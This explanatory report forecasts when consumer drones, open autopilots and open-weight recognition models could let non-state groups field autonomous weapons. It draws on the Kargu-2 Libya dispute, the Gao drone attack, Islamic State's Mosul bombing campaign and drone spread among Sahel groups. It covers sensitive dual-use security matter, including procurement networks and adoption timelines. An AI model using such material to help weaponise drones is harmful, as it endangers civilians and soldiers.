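# Forecasting when commodity AI components add up to dangerous autonomous capability

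## What exactly is being forecast?

Commodity autonomous capability is the ability of people outside state programmes to deploy harmful machines that act with little or no human control, using parts, programs and AI models that anyone can buy or download. Forecasting it means estimating who will gain this ability and when. Armies have had machines that find and attack targets for decades. But the components of a crude version are now consumer goods, so when other people can deploy one no longer depends only on what governments decide to build and sell.

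Anyone can get a commodity component without a licence or a state sponsor. Three kinds matter here. Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and they can pick out a person or a vehicle in a camera image. The open robotics stack consists of freely available autopilots and robot control frameworks, which let a machine sense its surroundings, navigate and move. Consumer hardware provides the machine's body, camera and small computer. Software-only agents, such as programs that break into computer networks, fall outside the subject because they need no hardware.

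A recognition model on its own can sort photographs, an autopilot without one can only fly where it has been told to go, and a drone with neither needs a pilot. Together they make a machine that can travel, find something and act on it. Whether that is worrying depends on what the machine is used for. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office, includes finding missing people among its civilian uses. A machine that can search a hillside for a lost walker can already do much of what it would need to do to hunt a person.

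A forecaster therefore can't date the capability from any single component. Model release dates and drone costs are easy to look up, but integration, the work of making separate components function reliably as one system, leaves far fewer public traces. Integration may also be hard to reverse once somebody has done it. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that once someone had adapted such software to kill, nobody could practically stop it from spreading, and that the only plausible restriction was on the physical machines.

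### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the share of a task that a machine does without a person's input. Remote piloting is at the low end, since a person flies the aircraft throughout, usually by watching live video. In automatic flight, a person sets a destination and the machine steers itself there, as a cruise missile does. Russell noted that non-state groups have already fielded home-made weapons of both kinds. With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target, but software steers the last stretch.

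Most arguments about "killer robots" concern the step in which a machine chooses its target. A person sends the machine towards an area, and software selects what to hit there by comparing sensor readings with a stored description of a type of target. Coordination among machines usually comes last in the list. Several machines divide a task and adjust to one another, so that the network behaves, in the words of the think tank CEPA, as "a single, focused entity".

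That order is useful, but coordination does not really build on the rest. Display companies fly more than 3,000 drones in formation along preplanned paths, and none of the drones chooses anything. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the 1980s, waits over an area alone and dives on any enemy radar it detects. A forecast therefore has to specify separately how much choosing and how much coordinating it covers.

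Official definitions mostly depend on whether the weapon chooses its own target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts weapons that, after activation, "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", in a statement reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a text for law students. The United States and Britain have backed a similar definition, quoted by the British campaign group Article 36 (2023), which also requires the weapon to "identify" the target. The extra requirement matters because a loose enough definition would count a land mine as a killer robot, as the journalist James Vincent pointed out in an article Rešlová also reproduces. The Harpy meets almost any definition, and if it counts, states reached this threshold some forty years ago.

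Commodity AI adds the ability to choose targets by their appearance. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent that a radar-hunting weapon will ignore a child in the street because the child does not carry a high-powered radar, whereas an image classifier might mistake the same child for a soldier. A forecast about commodity components concerns weapons that choose targets by appearance, so its wording should exclude mines and radar-hunting weapons.

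Russell argued that autonomy matters, even though piloted drones can already kill, because a small group has few pilots and so can fly few piloted weapons at once, while its size doesn't limit how many autonomous ones it can fly. He expected small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons to differ little from piloted ones, with remote assassination the likely exception. In very large numbers, he thought they could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions. The larger forecast requires more than integrating components. It assumes special-purpose chips that would shrink the machines to a few centimetres, and someone able to gather or build the weapons in bulk, which Russell thought intelligence services could detect. Forecasts about a few machines and about a great many have different bottlenecks, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

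### Four events and four dates

Two forecasters who agree about the technology and the degree of autonomy can still predict very different years, because "when it arrives" may refer to any of four threshold events, the observable events that determine whether a forecast has come true.

A working demonstration happens when anyone, whether a university, a company or an army, shows the whole system functioning under favourable conditions. The system becomes available to a modestly skilled group when people without specialist engineers could obtain the pieces and make them work. The first harmful use is the first attack carried out with the system. Use becomes routine when there have been enough attacks that defenders have to plan routinely for the next one.

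The gaps between these dates can be long. The Turkish firm STM announced its Kargu drone in 2017 and advertised an autonomous strike mode. The first alleged use of that mode dates from 2020 and is still disputed. Routine use can also come well after first use, as ordinary drone attacks show. In the Sahel and the Lake Chad Basin, armed groups went from a first documented strike in September 2023 to 245 incidents by July 2026, according to *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026).

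The order also does not always hold. A group with unusual talent or a generous patron may carry out the first attack years before an ordinary group could copy it. The capability may also become available without an attack, because nobody able to carry one out wants to.

Governments mostly want to know about availability, since that is when the number of possible attackers jumps, but it is the event they are least able to see. They see use, which comes late. Lyammouri and Milnes, writing for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, found that a strike in the region reflects months to years of preparation, and that a group has typically begun work on its next capability before it shows the current one in public. They judge that a defender who plans from the record of attacks relies on information eighteen months out of date. Their evidence is mostly about piloted drones.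 Machines that choose targets would probably lengthen this delay, because an observer may watch the first use without recognising it, as the Libyan case below illustrates.

### RUSI's three categories

The most useful classification of autonomous weapons by how easily they spread comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill, Cranny-Evans and Ashbridge, 2024) groups the weapons by who can get them and rates each group's likelihood of spreading and its impact.

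| Category | What it covers | Likelihood of spread | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Home-made systems from commercially available technology | Highest | Medium; individually fragile, troublesome in quantity |
| Military off the shelf | Finished weapons on sale to anyone with the money | High, slightly lower | Higher, especially in quantity |
| Boutique | Costly systems for specific, well-identified threats, such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Low beyond the wealthiest states | Very high |

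"Minimum viable product" is a software business term for the crudest version that works. RUSI's team rated it the largest proliferation risk because the software, hardware and expertise are all widely available, and because its likely users require only a small "adoption advantage", the team's term for the benefit a new weapon must bring before a particular user will adopt it. An established army already has artillery and missiles that may do the job better, and procedures built around them. A non-state group under pressure from a stronger enemy has less to give up.

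Two features of the analysis limit its use in forecasting. It uses the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, which it acknowledges is minimal because the weapon need not tell one kind of target from another. A machine that attacks whatever it meets would qualify. The finding that such weapons lie "within the reach of non-state actors" therefore depends partly on a broad definition, and forecasters should expect machines that reliably recognise a chosen kind of target to arrive later. The impact ratings also describe danger to Western armed forces, but a fragile device that poses little threat to a modern army could do a great deal of harm in a crowd.

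The paper also calls the spread of autonomous weapons "inevitable". That may well be right, but it is not a forecast, because it specifies no event or year and nothing that happens could prove it wrong.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces aligned with Libya's Government of National Accord, which the UN backed and Turkey armed, began an offensive that pushed Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel added that these systems had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Newspapers reported that the age of killer robots may have begun.

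The passage establishes much less. It describes how the weapons were configured, but not an attack in which that configuration was active. As the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) observed, it also does not establish that such a system killed anybody. Even Vincent's careful article took "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's forces, when in the Panel's text the phrase refers to their air-defence systems.

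The sourcing is no clearer. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traced the claim to a footnote that cites a single confidential source. In the Panel's report, that footnote is attached to a later sentence about electronic jamming, while a different note lists several sources, some of them confidential, for the whole section. A reader cannot tell which of these sources, if any, supported the claim of autonomy.

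STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied the report and insisted that an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times. The Turkish official Ismail Demir also denied it but conceded that the capability was technically possible, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both had a reason to deny it, and the company had boasted of the feature in its own advertising. Among independent experts, Kallenborn thought the Panel's wording "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used that way but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. McDonald's view seems closer to the evidence. The dispute may never end because, as Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 choosing its own target looks exactly like one under manual control.

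*AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) cites the episode as a possible first use in combat. However the dispute is resolved, the episode should not count as a data point for forecasting what commodity components can do. STM is a state-owned company, the Panel named Turkey as responsible for the transfer, and the recipients fought for a government with UN backing. Russell nonetheless described the Kargus as weapons "delivered to non-state actors", so writers differ even on how to label the user.

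### The Gao attack

On 11 March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mostly Tuareg separatist coalition in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. ADF's *Malian insurgents attack with drones* (2026) gives the same number. Lyammouri and Milnes call it the first claimed drone swarm by a non-state group in the region, but they explain in a footnote that by "swarm" they mean only a large coordinated launch. They think the attack fits the lowest tier of GAO's definition, in which one ground station or one lead drone controls the rest. The attack does not meet the definitions they attribute to NATO and the US Department of Homeland Security, which require the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate with each other in flight.

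Even GAO's definition, which sets a minimum of three drones, requires them to cooperate "with limited need for human attention and control". If a separate pilot flew each of the 25 drones, the attack would arguably not meet that definition either.

No single definition has been generally adopted because different definitions serve different people. Haider and Schmidt (2022) wrote *Defining the Swarm* at a NATO-accredited centre for air power when the alliance still had no agreed definition. They explained that a developer cares how the machines coordinate, while a defender cares how many there are and what they seem to be doing. Gao easily meets the definition they proposed, which is based on what an observer can see: several machines in formation, behaving in a coordinated way towards an objective, whatever controls them.

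A forecaster who predicted in 2024 that a non-state group would launch a swarm in the Sahel by the end of 2026 was right by one official definition and wrong by two others. The stricter wording is better for this subject because twenty-five drones are dangerous to the people below them, but the number alone is not evidence of autonomy.

### What counts as outside a state programme

Gao raises another difficulty. Ulf Laessing of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation told AFP that the FLA, like the region's jihadists, relies on commercially available drones that it has improved. In the same story, published by eNCA as *From Donbas to the desert*, FLA spokesman Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane denied that the group had received drones, weapons or any other equipment from Ukraine. He also said that some members had trained in Ukraine on first-person-view drones, which are small, fast and flown by live video,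 and had then taught others at home.

Other accounts disagree about Ukraine's role. After an ambush killed dozens of Russian mercenaries in July 2024, a Ukrainian military intelligence spokesman said his side had given the rebels necessary information "and not just information", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine says it provided intel key to ambush of Wagner fighters* (2024). The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Targets Russian Forces in Sahel* summarises a later allegation by *Le Monde* that Ukraine had also supplied drones. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejected all such claims, according to Bukvy's *Ukraine denies it aids rebels in Mali*.

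A state can contribute equipment, skill or intelligence, and each affects a forecast differently. Equipment is the easy case. In September 2019, 25 drones and missiles struck Saudi oil facilities, also in two waves. O'Neill and colleagues write that Iranian forces reportedly facilitated the attack and possibly launched it, with weapons developed for use against regional opponents. The attack superficially resembles Gao, but it isn't evidence of what a buyer of consumer goods can do.

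A rule for skill is harder to set. It is better to include groups that a state has trained, apply the commodity test only to the components, and report separately what groups with no known state training have done. A state-trained group's success does not show what an unaided group could manage, but excluding such groups would be nearly unworkable. Training passes from person to person, as Ramadane's account shows, and after one round of teaching nobody can trace where the knowledge began. Exclusion would also leave out many of the groups that defenders face.

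### A question that can be settled

Put together, these choices give a question that two people who disagree could both accept in advance:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will a non-state armed group kill or injure a person, or damage property, with an uncrewed machine that it built from commodity components and that chose its own target?

It resolves "yes" only if an attack meets all of these conditions:

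1. The attacker is an organisation that uses force and is not part of a state. Forces fighting for a government with UN recognition do not qualify. Help from a state does not disqualify a group.
2. The vehicle, its computer, its control software and its AI model were all on open sale or free to download, without a licence, at the time of the attack. The group may have altered them. The condition does not extend to the weapon on board. A finished military product such as the Kargu-2 fails.
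3. After launch, software selected the particular target by classifying images or similar sensor data, and no person picked or approved that target. Flight to stored coordinates fails, as does terminal guidance towards something a pilot had marked. Mines and radar-hunting munitions fail too.
4. Investigators examined the recovered machine, its software or its records, and at least two bodies with separate access to that evidence, such as a UN panel and a government laboratory, reached the same finding. Video, advertising, and the claims or denials of the parties are not enough.
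5. The date of the attack decides whether it falls within the period, but evidence may come in until 31 December 2033.

Libya does not meet the first, second or fourth condition. Gao meets the first and perhaps the second, but nothing in the published accounts above satisfies the third.

Under the evidence rule, a "no" in 2033 will mean that nobody proved such an attack, though one may have taken place. Forecasters therefore have to estimate both the chance of an attack and the chance that investigators could prove it. Someone who puts these at 60 per cent and 50 per cent should answer 30 per cent.

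Companion questions can cover the other threshold events. A demonstration could mean a published trial, by anyone, of a complete system built from commodity components. Routine use could mean ten proven attacks by at least three groups within twelve months. No one should test availability directly, so it needs a harmless substitute: whether a team without specialist training, given a fixed budget and deadline, can get a machine to find and follow a marked object on a closed range.

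## How did hobby drones become weapons of war?

Armed groups have already gone from first experiments with hobby drones, a commodity component, to routine attacks, and outsiders can date most of the steps. This case is more useful for studying how fast people adopt a machine than for studying autonomy. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, a report for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, found no demonstrated case in which the jihadist group Islamic State flew drones without a pilot controlling them. The group's drone use would therefore not have met the third condition of the question above, regardless of how many drones it flew.

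### Failed plots and state-backed programmes

Terrorists were interested in using remote-controlled aircraft as weapons about twenty years before they succeeded. In 1993 and 1994 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, bought remote-controlled helicopters and tested them for an assassination with nerve gas. The helicopters crashed, and the sect reportedly used trucks instead. Rassler (2016), in *Remotely Piloted Innovation*, treats this as the earliest known case. In 2001 al-Qaeda considered a remote-controlled attack on the G8 summit in Genoa, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In 2011 an American plotted to fly explosive model aircraft into government buildings, with help from men who worked for the FBI but who he thought were from al-Qaeda.

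Rassler counted seven cases up to late 2016 in which someone had a drone and apparently meant to arm it, excluding the few groups that succeeded. The authorities stopped six of these plots, and in the seventh the plotters chose another method. The count can't include plots that nobody discovered, but it shows that the idea was old and that several unconnected people had it.

Two groups built lasting drone programmes in this period, both with help from Iran. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, began by intercepting poorly encrypted video from Israeli drones, and in 1997 it used what it had learned to ambush a team of naval commandos and kill twelve of them (Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage, 2020, *Drone imagery in Islamic State propaganda*). In 2004 it flew its own drone into Israeli airspace. In September 2014 it claimed that one of its drones had fired a missile and killed more than twenty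 fighters in Syria, but Rassler could find only Iranian media reports to support the claim.

The Palestinian group Hamas was slower. Its supporters were discussing model-aircraft bombs online by early 2003, and that February Hamas announced that an Israeli strike had killed six of its members as they assembled a drone. In 2014 it sent at least two drones into Israel, which shot two down with Patriot missiles.

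These programmes show what a group can do with a patron's help, so they provide little evidence about what commodity components make possible. Islamic State is the better case, because Speckhard and AbiNajm found no evidence that it relied on any state for its drones.

### From camera to weapon

The Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a small drone with four rotors, in 2013. By July 2016, ordinary American shops were selling the fourth model, according to Small Wars Journal. Rassler cites a comparison of 202 consumer drones of that time, which had a median price of $600, an average flight time of 18 minutes and an average range of 1,400 metres.

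Islamic State's interest also goes back to 2013. That June, Iraqi authorities arrested five men and accused them of planning a chemical attack with model helicopters, though nobody independently confirmed the plot. The first definite use came in August 2014, when the group published aerial footage of a Syrian air base near Raqqa that it had scouted and then captured. Peter Layton, who describes the episode for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the group went on to use drones to correct artillery fire, film its attacks and guide suicide car bombs through side streets. For two years, it used hobby drones mainly for their cameras.

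It is less clear who first armed a hobby drone. Kurdish fighters reported an exploding drone near the Syrian town of Kobane in December 2015, but Rassler could not confirm it. Hezbollah reportedly dropped two small bombs from a modified commercial drone in August 2016, and Jund al-Aqsa, a Syrian jihadist group, dropped explosives from another in September. Islamic State used explosive drones at least three times that autumn. The third attack, which the Jamestown Foundation dates to 2 October 2016, killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded two French soldiers. If Hezbollah's missile claim is false, the two Kurdish fighters were the first people killed by a terrorist group's drone.

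The Kurds had brought the drone down and taken it back to their base, and they died when a bomb hidden inside it exploded as they inspected it. Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova (2017) judged in *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* that such a trick would work only occasionally. The lasting change was the drone bombing that followed, as Iraqi forces fought to retake Mosul, the country's second-largest city.

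Sources give three starting dates for Islamic State's drone bombing, which mark the first attacks, the first official confirmation and the start of the publicity. Layton puts the first attacks in early November 2016. AFP's *IS using hobby drones to bomb Iraqi forces in Mosul* (2017) reports that a US colonel confirmed the practice on 11 January 2017 and said Iraqi troops were already bringing down many of the aircraft. The group announced the capability in a video on 24 January, so anyone who relied on its publications learned of the bombing about eleven weeks late.

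IntelCenter's *Islamic State (IS) Weaponized Drone Attacks in Iraq & Syria* (2017) counts no published images of armed drone attacks before that video, but five videos and 135 photographs in the next thirty days.

### How large was the campaign?

In January 2017 the US-led coalition was observing about one Islamic State drone a day. On the worst day, early that year, 70 drones were in the air over 24 hours, with 12 "killer bees" overhead at one point, according to General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command. He said the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt".

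Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of the group's drone flights that were armed. Dividing 12 by 70 does not give that share, because 70 is the total for a whole day and 12 is the number overhead at one moment. Other armed drones may have flown at other hours. The group's propaganda cannot supply the figure either, because it shows what the group wanted people to see. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage collected 524 drone-related images that the group published between October 2016 and December 2018. Of these, 281 concerned drone strikes and 160 showed suicide car bombings filmed from above.

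Counts of attacks differ even more. The German organisation IMI (2017), citing only a tweet, reports that the consultancy Armament Research Services used interviews and photographs to estimate at least 200 armed drone attacks in February 2017 alone. But *Killer toys* (Waters, 2018) reports little more than 200 for all of 2017. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage give the exact number in that database as 208.

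Most of the gap comes from differences in what was counted. The analyst Nick Waters collected only attacks that the group had chosen to publicise, so his count of 208 is best read as a minimum. He told Motherboard that such a record leaves out missions that missed, malfunctioned or ended with the drone shot down.

Rassler gives a middle estimate of 60 to more than 100 bombings a month at the peak, which he places in spring 2017. The two articles he cites for that rate both date from February, so they are better evidence for the start of the surge than for its peak. If the rate held from February to June, the group made roughly 300 to 500 attacks in that period. The consultancy's rate would give 1,000. A fighter near Raqqa told French journalists in June that drones attacked his position alone 15 or 16 times a day. If other positions had the same experience, even 1,000 would be too low. One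 man's estimate isn't enough to show that, but it is a reason not to treat 1,000 as the maximum.

The drones killed few people relative to the number of attacks. Military officials believed the bombs had killed more than a dozen people by September 2017, or very roughly one for every sixteen attacks in Waters's database. Rassler adds that they injured dozens more. That injury count is probably too low, since a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day. The accounts may differ because officials counted soldiers more carefully than civilians, and the busy surgeon may have blamed drones for other shrapnel wounds.

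Much of what the drones did also isn't reflected in a death toll. Troops scattered when they heard one, and a resident of Mosul said that nobody could leave the house without checking the sky. Layton thinks the harassment damaged morale and slowed the recapture of the city. A forecasting threshold based on mass casualties would therefore not have counted this episode, even though the general whose forces faced it called it their most daunting problem.

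### Sixteen sellers and a central office

Rassler found that Islamic State bought drones and related equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The company total combines two quite different sets of evidence.

The first set comes from terrorism cases in several countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers used technology firms in Britain and elsewhere as fronts, and their network bought goods from nine companies in the United States and Canada between October 2014 and August 2015. Investigators believe the goods were mostly for a project to counter the coalition's drones. The second set comes from Conflict Armament Research, a weapons-tracing organisation that investigated nine commercial drones recovered in Iraq and identified seven sellers, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. Only these seven of the sixteen companies have a documented link to finished drones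 found on the battlefield.

No company appears in both sets. Rassler thinks the group may have run several purchasing networks at once, though it may also have changed suppliers over time. The brothers' case favours the first explanation. In December 2015 an air strike killed one of them in Syria, and police arrested their associates in Britain and Bangladesh. The bombing campaign still began eleven months later. Spanish police say the surviving brother had rebuilt the business under another name, and they arrested him only in September 2017, when the campaign was nearly over.

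Some of the purchases were conspicuous. One seller accepted twelve identical orders in one day, worth more than $16,000 together, for delivery to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from territory the group held. The transactions still appear to have been legal.

Islamic State had to plan its drone campaign and modify the drones it bought. Forms found in Mosul show that fighters recorded their flights in 2015 for a brigade under the group's manufacturing committee, and "bombing" was already one of the missions they could tick. Rassler concludes that the apparently sudden campaign followed at least a year of planning. The group's changes to shop-bought drones were few, cheap and easy to repeat, so a central office could turn a supply of hobby drones into a fleet.

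It is less certain how central that office was. The best evidence of standardised production concerns the group's rockets and mortars, and Rassler extends it to drones by analogy. Waters found that munitions from Mosul, an industrial city, were fairly uniform. Raqqa seemed to depend on smaller workshops, and quality elsewhere was doubtful. The group may have centralised purchasing and record-keeping more than manufacturing.

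### How long each step took

These dates give four lags, each of which depends on a choice of start and finish.

| Step | Start | Finish | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product to first known military use | Phantom released, 2013 | Air base footage, August 2014 | 8 to 20 months |
| First use to first killing | August 2014 | 2 October 2016 | 26 months |
| First killing to routine attacks | October 2016 | February 2017 | 4 months |
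| Peak to effective response | Spring 2017 | September 2017 | 4 to 6 months |

The longest delay was between the group's first flight of a camera drone and its first deadly drone attack. For more than two years, defenders could see the group using drones and could reasonably have expected it to arm them. After it did, attacks took about four months to become routine.

Rassler noticed a similar delay with Hezbollah. The group took seven years to go from its first evident interest in drones to a flight over Israel, while Islamic State took about one year to go from interest to use. But both groups took roughly two years to go from a first public flight to reports of an explosive drone. Cheap hardware seems to have shortened the first stage much more than the second. Two cases are a very small sample, though, and for Islamic State the comparison relies on the unconfirmed report of December 2015.

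The last lag is the hardest to interpret, because several things happened together. DJI put software no-fly zones over much of Iraq and Syria in April 2017. Over the summer, American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for the drone programme. The Pentagon launched a $700 million crash effort to develop countermeasures against a group that had been spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July. Reported sightings fell to seven in September.

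US officers credited the air strikes with the decline in drone attacks, at least in the short term. The loss of Mosul probably mattered as much, because Islamic State lost workshops, airspace and nearby targets. If so, a future defender can't expect to recover in six months unless it can also retake a city. The group could still attack with drones well after the peak. On 24 October 2017, it used two small drones to destroy a Syrian army ammunition depot at Deir az-Zour, arguably the most damaging attack of the campaign.

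### Long plateaus and short bursts

Some scholars of terrorism describe this history as a "punctuated equilibrium", a term biologists use for the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change in short bursts. They see a plateau from the 1990s to 2014, when groups experimented with drones; a burst from 2014 to 2018, when Islamic State armed commercial drones in quantity; and a second plateau from 2018 to 2024, when other groups copied its methods. They think the war in Ukraine is now setting off another burst.

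The outline is broadly right. A forecaster extending the 1993–2013 trend would have predicted a few more failed plots. But the burst was much shorter than four years. Islamic State spent the first half of that period on reconnaissance and filming, and nearly all the recorded bombing took place between November 2016 and the autumn of 2017.

The first plateau also included some progress. Hezbollah went from intercepting video to flying drones over Israel and, by its own account, to firing missiles. Excluding Hezbollah because Iran helped it would limit the theory to groups without a patron.

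Yemen's Houthi movement raises the same difficulty for the second plateau. By 2018 it had claimed a drone attack on Dubai's airport, some 1,200 kilometres away. A UN panel later estimated the drone's range at about 1,500 kilometres, whereas the quadcopters over Mosul flew a kilometre or two. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage list the Houthis with Hezbollah and Islamic State as the only groups that appeared, by 2020, to have killed with armed drones. The Houthis used parts from the world market, but Iran supplied designs, training and technical help. They are therefore an exception if the plateau describes everything armed groups could do, but not if it describes only what they could do without a state's help.

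"Plateau" also describes the methods better than the harm. Between 2018 and 2024, many more groups, in Africa and elsewhere, adopted the Islamic State's approach. October 2023 saw the most consequential use of the technique up to that point, seven years after it first appeared. Hamas used small commercial drones to knock out observation towers and cameras along the Gaza border, which helped its fighters break through.

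Another objection is that some of the apparent suddenness comes from publicity. Armed groups hide their preparations and then advertise their successes, so even steady progress will look sudden from outside. Published images of bombing went from none to 135 photographs in a month, but Layton describes attacks that had "steadily escalated" since November, and the group's forms listed bombing as a mission in 2015.

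The account gives forecasters good reason to doubt that a quiet period will last, but no way to predict when the next burst of activity will begin, because the periods were defined in hindsight. In a separate chapter on the same programme, Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage call Islamic State's path "one of many pathways of non-state drone development", so the next group may not go through these stages in the same order.

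### What was missing before 2014?

Neither intent nor money was the obstacle to using hobby drones as weapons. The intent goes back to Aum Shinrikyo, and in 2012 a writer sympathetic to al-Qaeda was already asking why "the brothers" did not simply buy such aircraft from toy shops. Aum could afford agricultural helicopters, and a typical consumer drone later cost less than many telephones.

Better hardware is a more plausible explanation. Aum's helicopters crashed, and Hamas supporters in 2003 got stuck on how to control a model aircraft at a distance and how little it could carry. The Phantom and its rivals offered stable flight and live video out of the box. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, provide a rough test of this explanation. They had territory, a long record of innovation and enough skill to smuggle in light aircraft, reassemble them and bomb an air base. Rassler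 was surprised to find no sign that they had tried drones. He considers timing a possible explanation, since consumer drones were becoming capable just as the Tigers were collapsing. The Tigers may also have preferred aircraft with pilots.

But a campaign took more than hardware. Anyone could buy a Phantom in 2013, yet as late as October 2016 Rassler could find no drone plot outside Iraq and Syria by an individual inspired by Islamic State. The four groups he credited with a sustained programme (Hezbollah, Hamas, Islamic State and a second Syrian jihadist group) all held territory. There they had room to train pilots and run workshops, and Islamic State also had captured factories. Holding territory also put a large, slow-moving enemy within range of a drone that could fly little more than a kilometre.

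Hobby drones most likely became weapons of war when they did because, before 2014, no group without a state patron had usable hardware, territory and a capable organisation at the same time. The Phantom appeared in 2013 and Islamic State took Mosul in June 2014, too close together for this one case to show how much each factor contributed. Territory and organisation seem to matter much more for hundreds of attacks than for a single one. In October 2017, police in Guanajuato, a Mexican state that several drug gangs were fighting over, arrested four men with a rifle and a commercial drone rigged to drop an explosive.

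## How fast does drone capability now spread between armed groups?

Islamic State was bombing Iraqi troops from hobby drones by November 2016, but almost seven years passed before anyone documented an armed group doing the same in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. First-person-view (FPV) drones took much less time to arrive. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) dates their rapid spread in Ukraine to 2023, and at least one Sahelian group was flying them by February 2025. Other groups in the region now often adopt a technique within months of its arrival.

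The best evidence on the speed of this spread comes from Lyammouri and Milnes, who analysed 245 incidents in Mali and six nearby countries between 1 September 2023 and 3 July 2026. They follow four groups. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel. The FLA, the separatist group behind the Gao attack, sometimes fights alongside JNIM. The other two are Islamic State affiliates, West Africa Province (ISWAP) around Lake Chad and Sahel Province (ISSP) further west.

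### Counting 245 incidents

Lyammouri and Milnes worked from public reports, including news stories, conflict monitors' records and posts by the groups themselves. They gave an AI model the reports and rules for breaking down an attack and defining each capability. The model extracted the details and flagged inconsistencies for analysts to review. Where a report lacked the number of drones or the pilot's skill level, Lyammouri and Milnes estimated a range from other cases in the region and from Ukrainian data. Their dates are therefore more reliable than their skill estimates.

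The date of JNIM's first kamikaze drone attack depends on the definition used. Lyammouri and Milnes call a drone "kamikaze" only if it flies into its target and explodes. They excluded two JNIM strikes in March 2025 because reports didn't make clear whether the drones had done this, so they date the first attack to April 2025, in Togo. ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) dates it to 2023.

Like Waters's count for Islamic State, the dataset leaves out most failures because it contains only published cases. Some of the 245 cases may not have been strikes. At Niamey airport in January 2026, for example, the drones may only have done reconnaissance for fighters on the ground.

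Lyammouri and Milnes found that 32 per cent of attacks fell between April and June, and they advise defenders to raise their readiness before then. Part of that peak is probably an artefact, because attacks were becoming more frequent and the count stops on 3 July. It therefore includes the spring of the latest year but not the rainy season that followed.

### Four timelines

The table uses the dates in the 2026 study and notes where other accounts differ.

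| Group | First strike | First FPV strike | First coordinated drone-and-ground assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| JNIM | September 2023 | February 2025 | June 2025 (February if scouting counts) |
| FLA | July 2024 | June 2025 (perhaps February) | April 2026, with JNIM |
| ISWAP | December 2024 | December 2024 (type uncertain) | January 2026 |
| ISSP | January 2026 (perhaps May 2025) | None confirmed (perhaps May 2025) | January 2026 |

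In its first drone attack, JNIM dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded, according to records that Corey-Boulet and colleagues obtained from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a monitoring organisation.

The FPV dates are the least certain. Lyammouri and Milnes describe ISWAP's first attack as "FPV-class". Their paper from a year earlier, *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Milnes and Lyammouri, 2025), listed an armed quadcopter at the same base. The same sentence credited ISSP with an FPV drone in May 2025, but the later study leaves out that case and treats the Niamey attack as ISSP's confirmed FPV debut.

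ADF reports that ISSP used nearly a dozen armed drones in the Niamey airport attack, but *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* (Serwat, 2026) notes that other reports mention only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Serwat, an ACLED analyst, also noticed fighters speaking Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad, in an Islamic State video of the attack. That may mean that ISWAP lent ISSP its more experienced operators, in which case ISSP had not yet built its own drone capability.

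### Have the lags shrunk?

Lyammouri and Milnes write that the lag between groups has narrowed "to as little as two months". The gap between ISWAP's FPV-class attack in late December 2024 and JNIM's first FPV use in February 2025 is consistent with that figure. But two months is close to the minimum, and the other gaps vary widely.

Armed drones took ten months to pass from JNIM to the FLA, another five to reach ISWAP, and another thirteen to reach ISSP. FPV strikes took two months to reach a second group and four more to reach a third. Coordinated assaults took seven months to pass from JNIM to ISWAP, reached ISSP that same month, and reached the FLA three months later. The median of these eight gaps is between four and five months.

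Later techniques spread faster than the first one, which supports the claim that lags have narrowed. But a group that already has pilots, suppliers and a workshop has less to learn for its second technique than for its first, so its later lags would shrink even if knowledge spread between groups no faster than before.

The two-month gap also may not be the time one group took to learn from the other. ISWAP and JNIM belong to rival movements, and Niger lies between the places where the two attacks happened. Both could watch the same footage from Ukraine and buy similar drones, so they might have adopted FPVs at nearly the same time without any contact. If ISWAP's drone was an ordinary quadcopter after all, the two attacks are not an example of FPVs spreading between groups.

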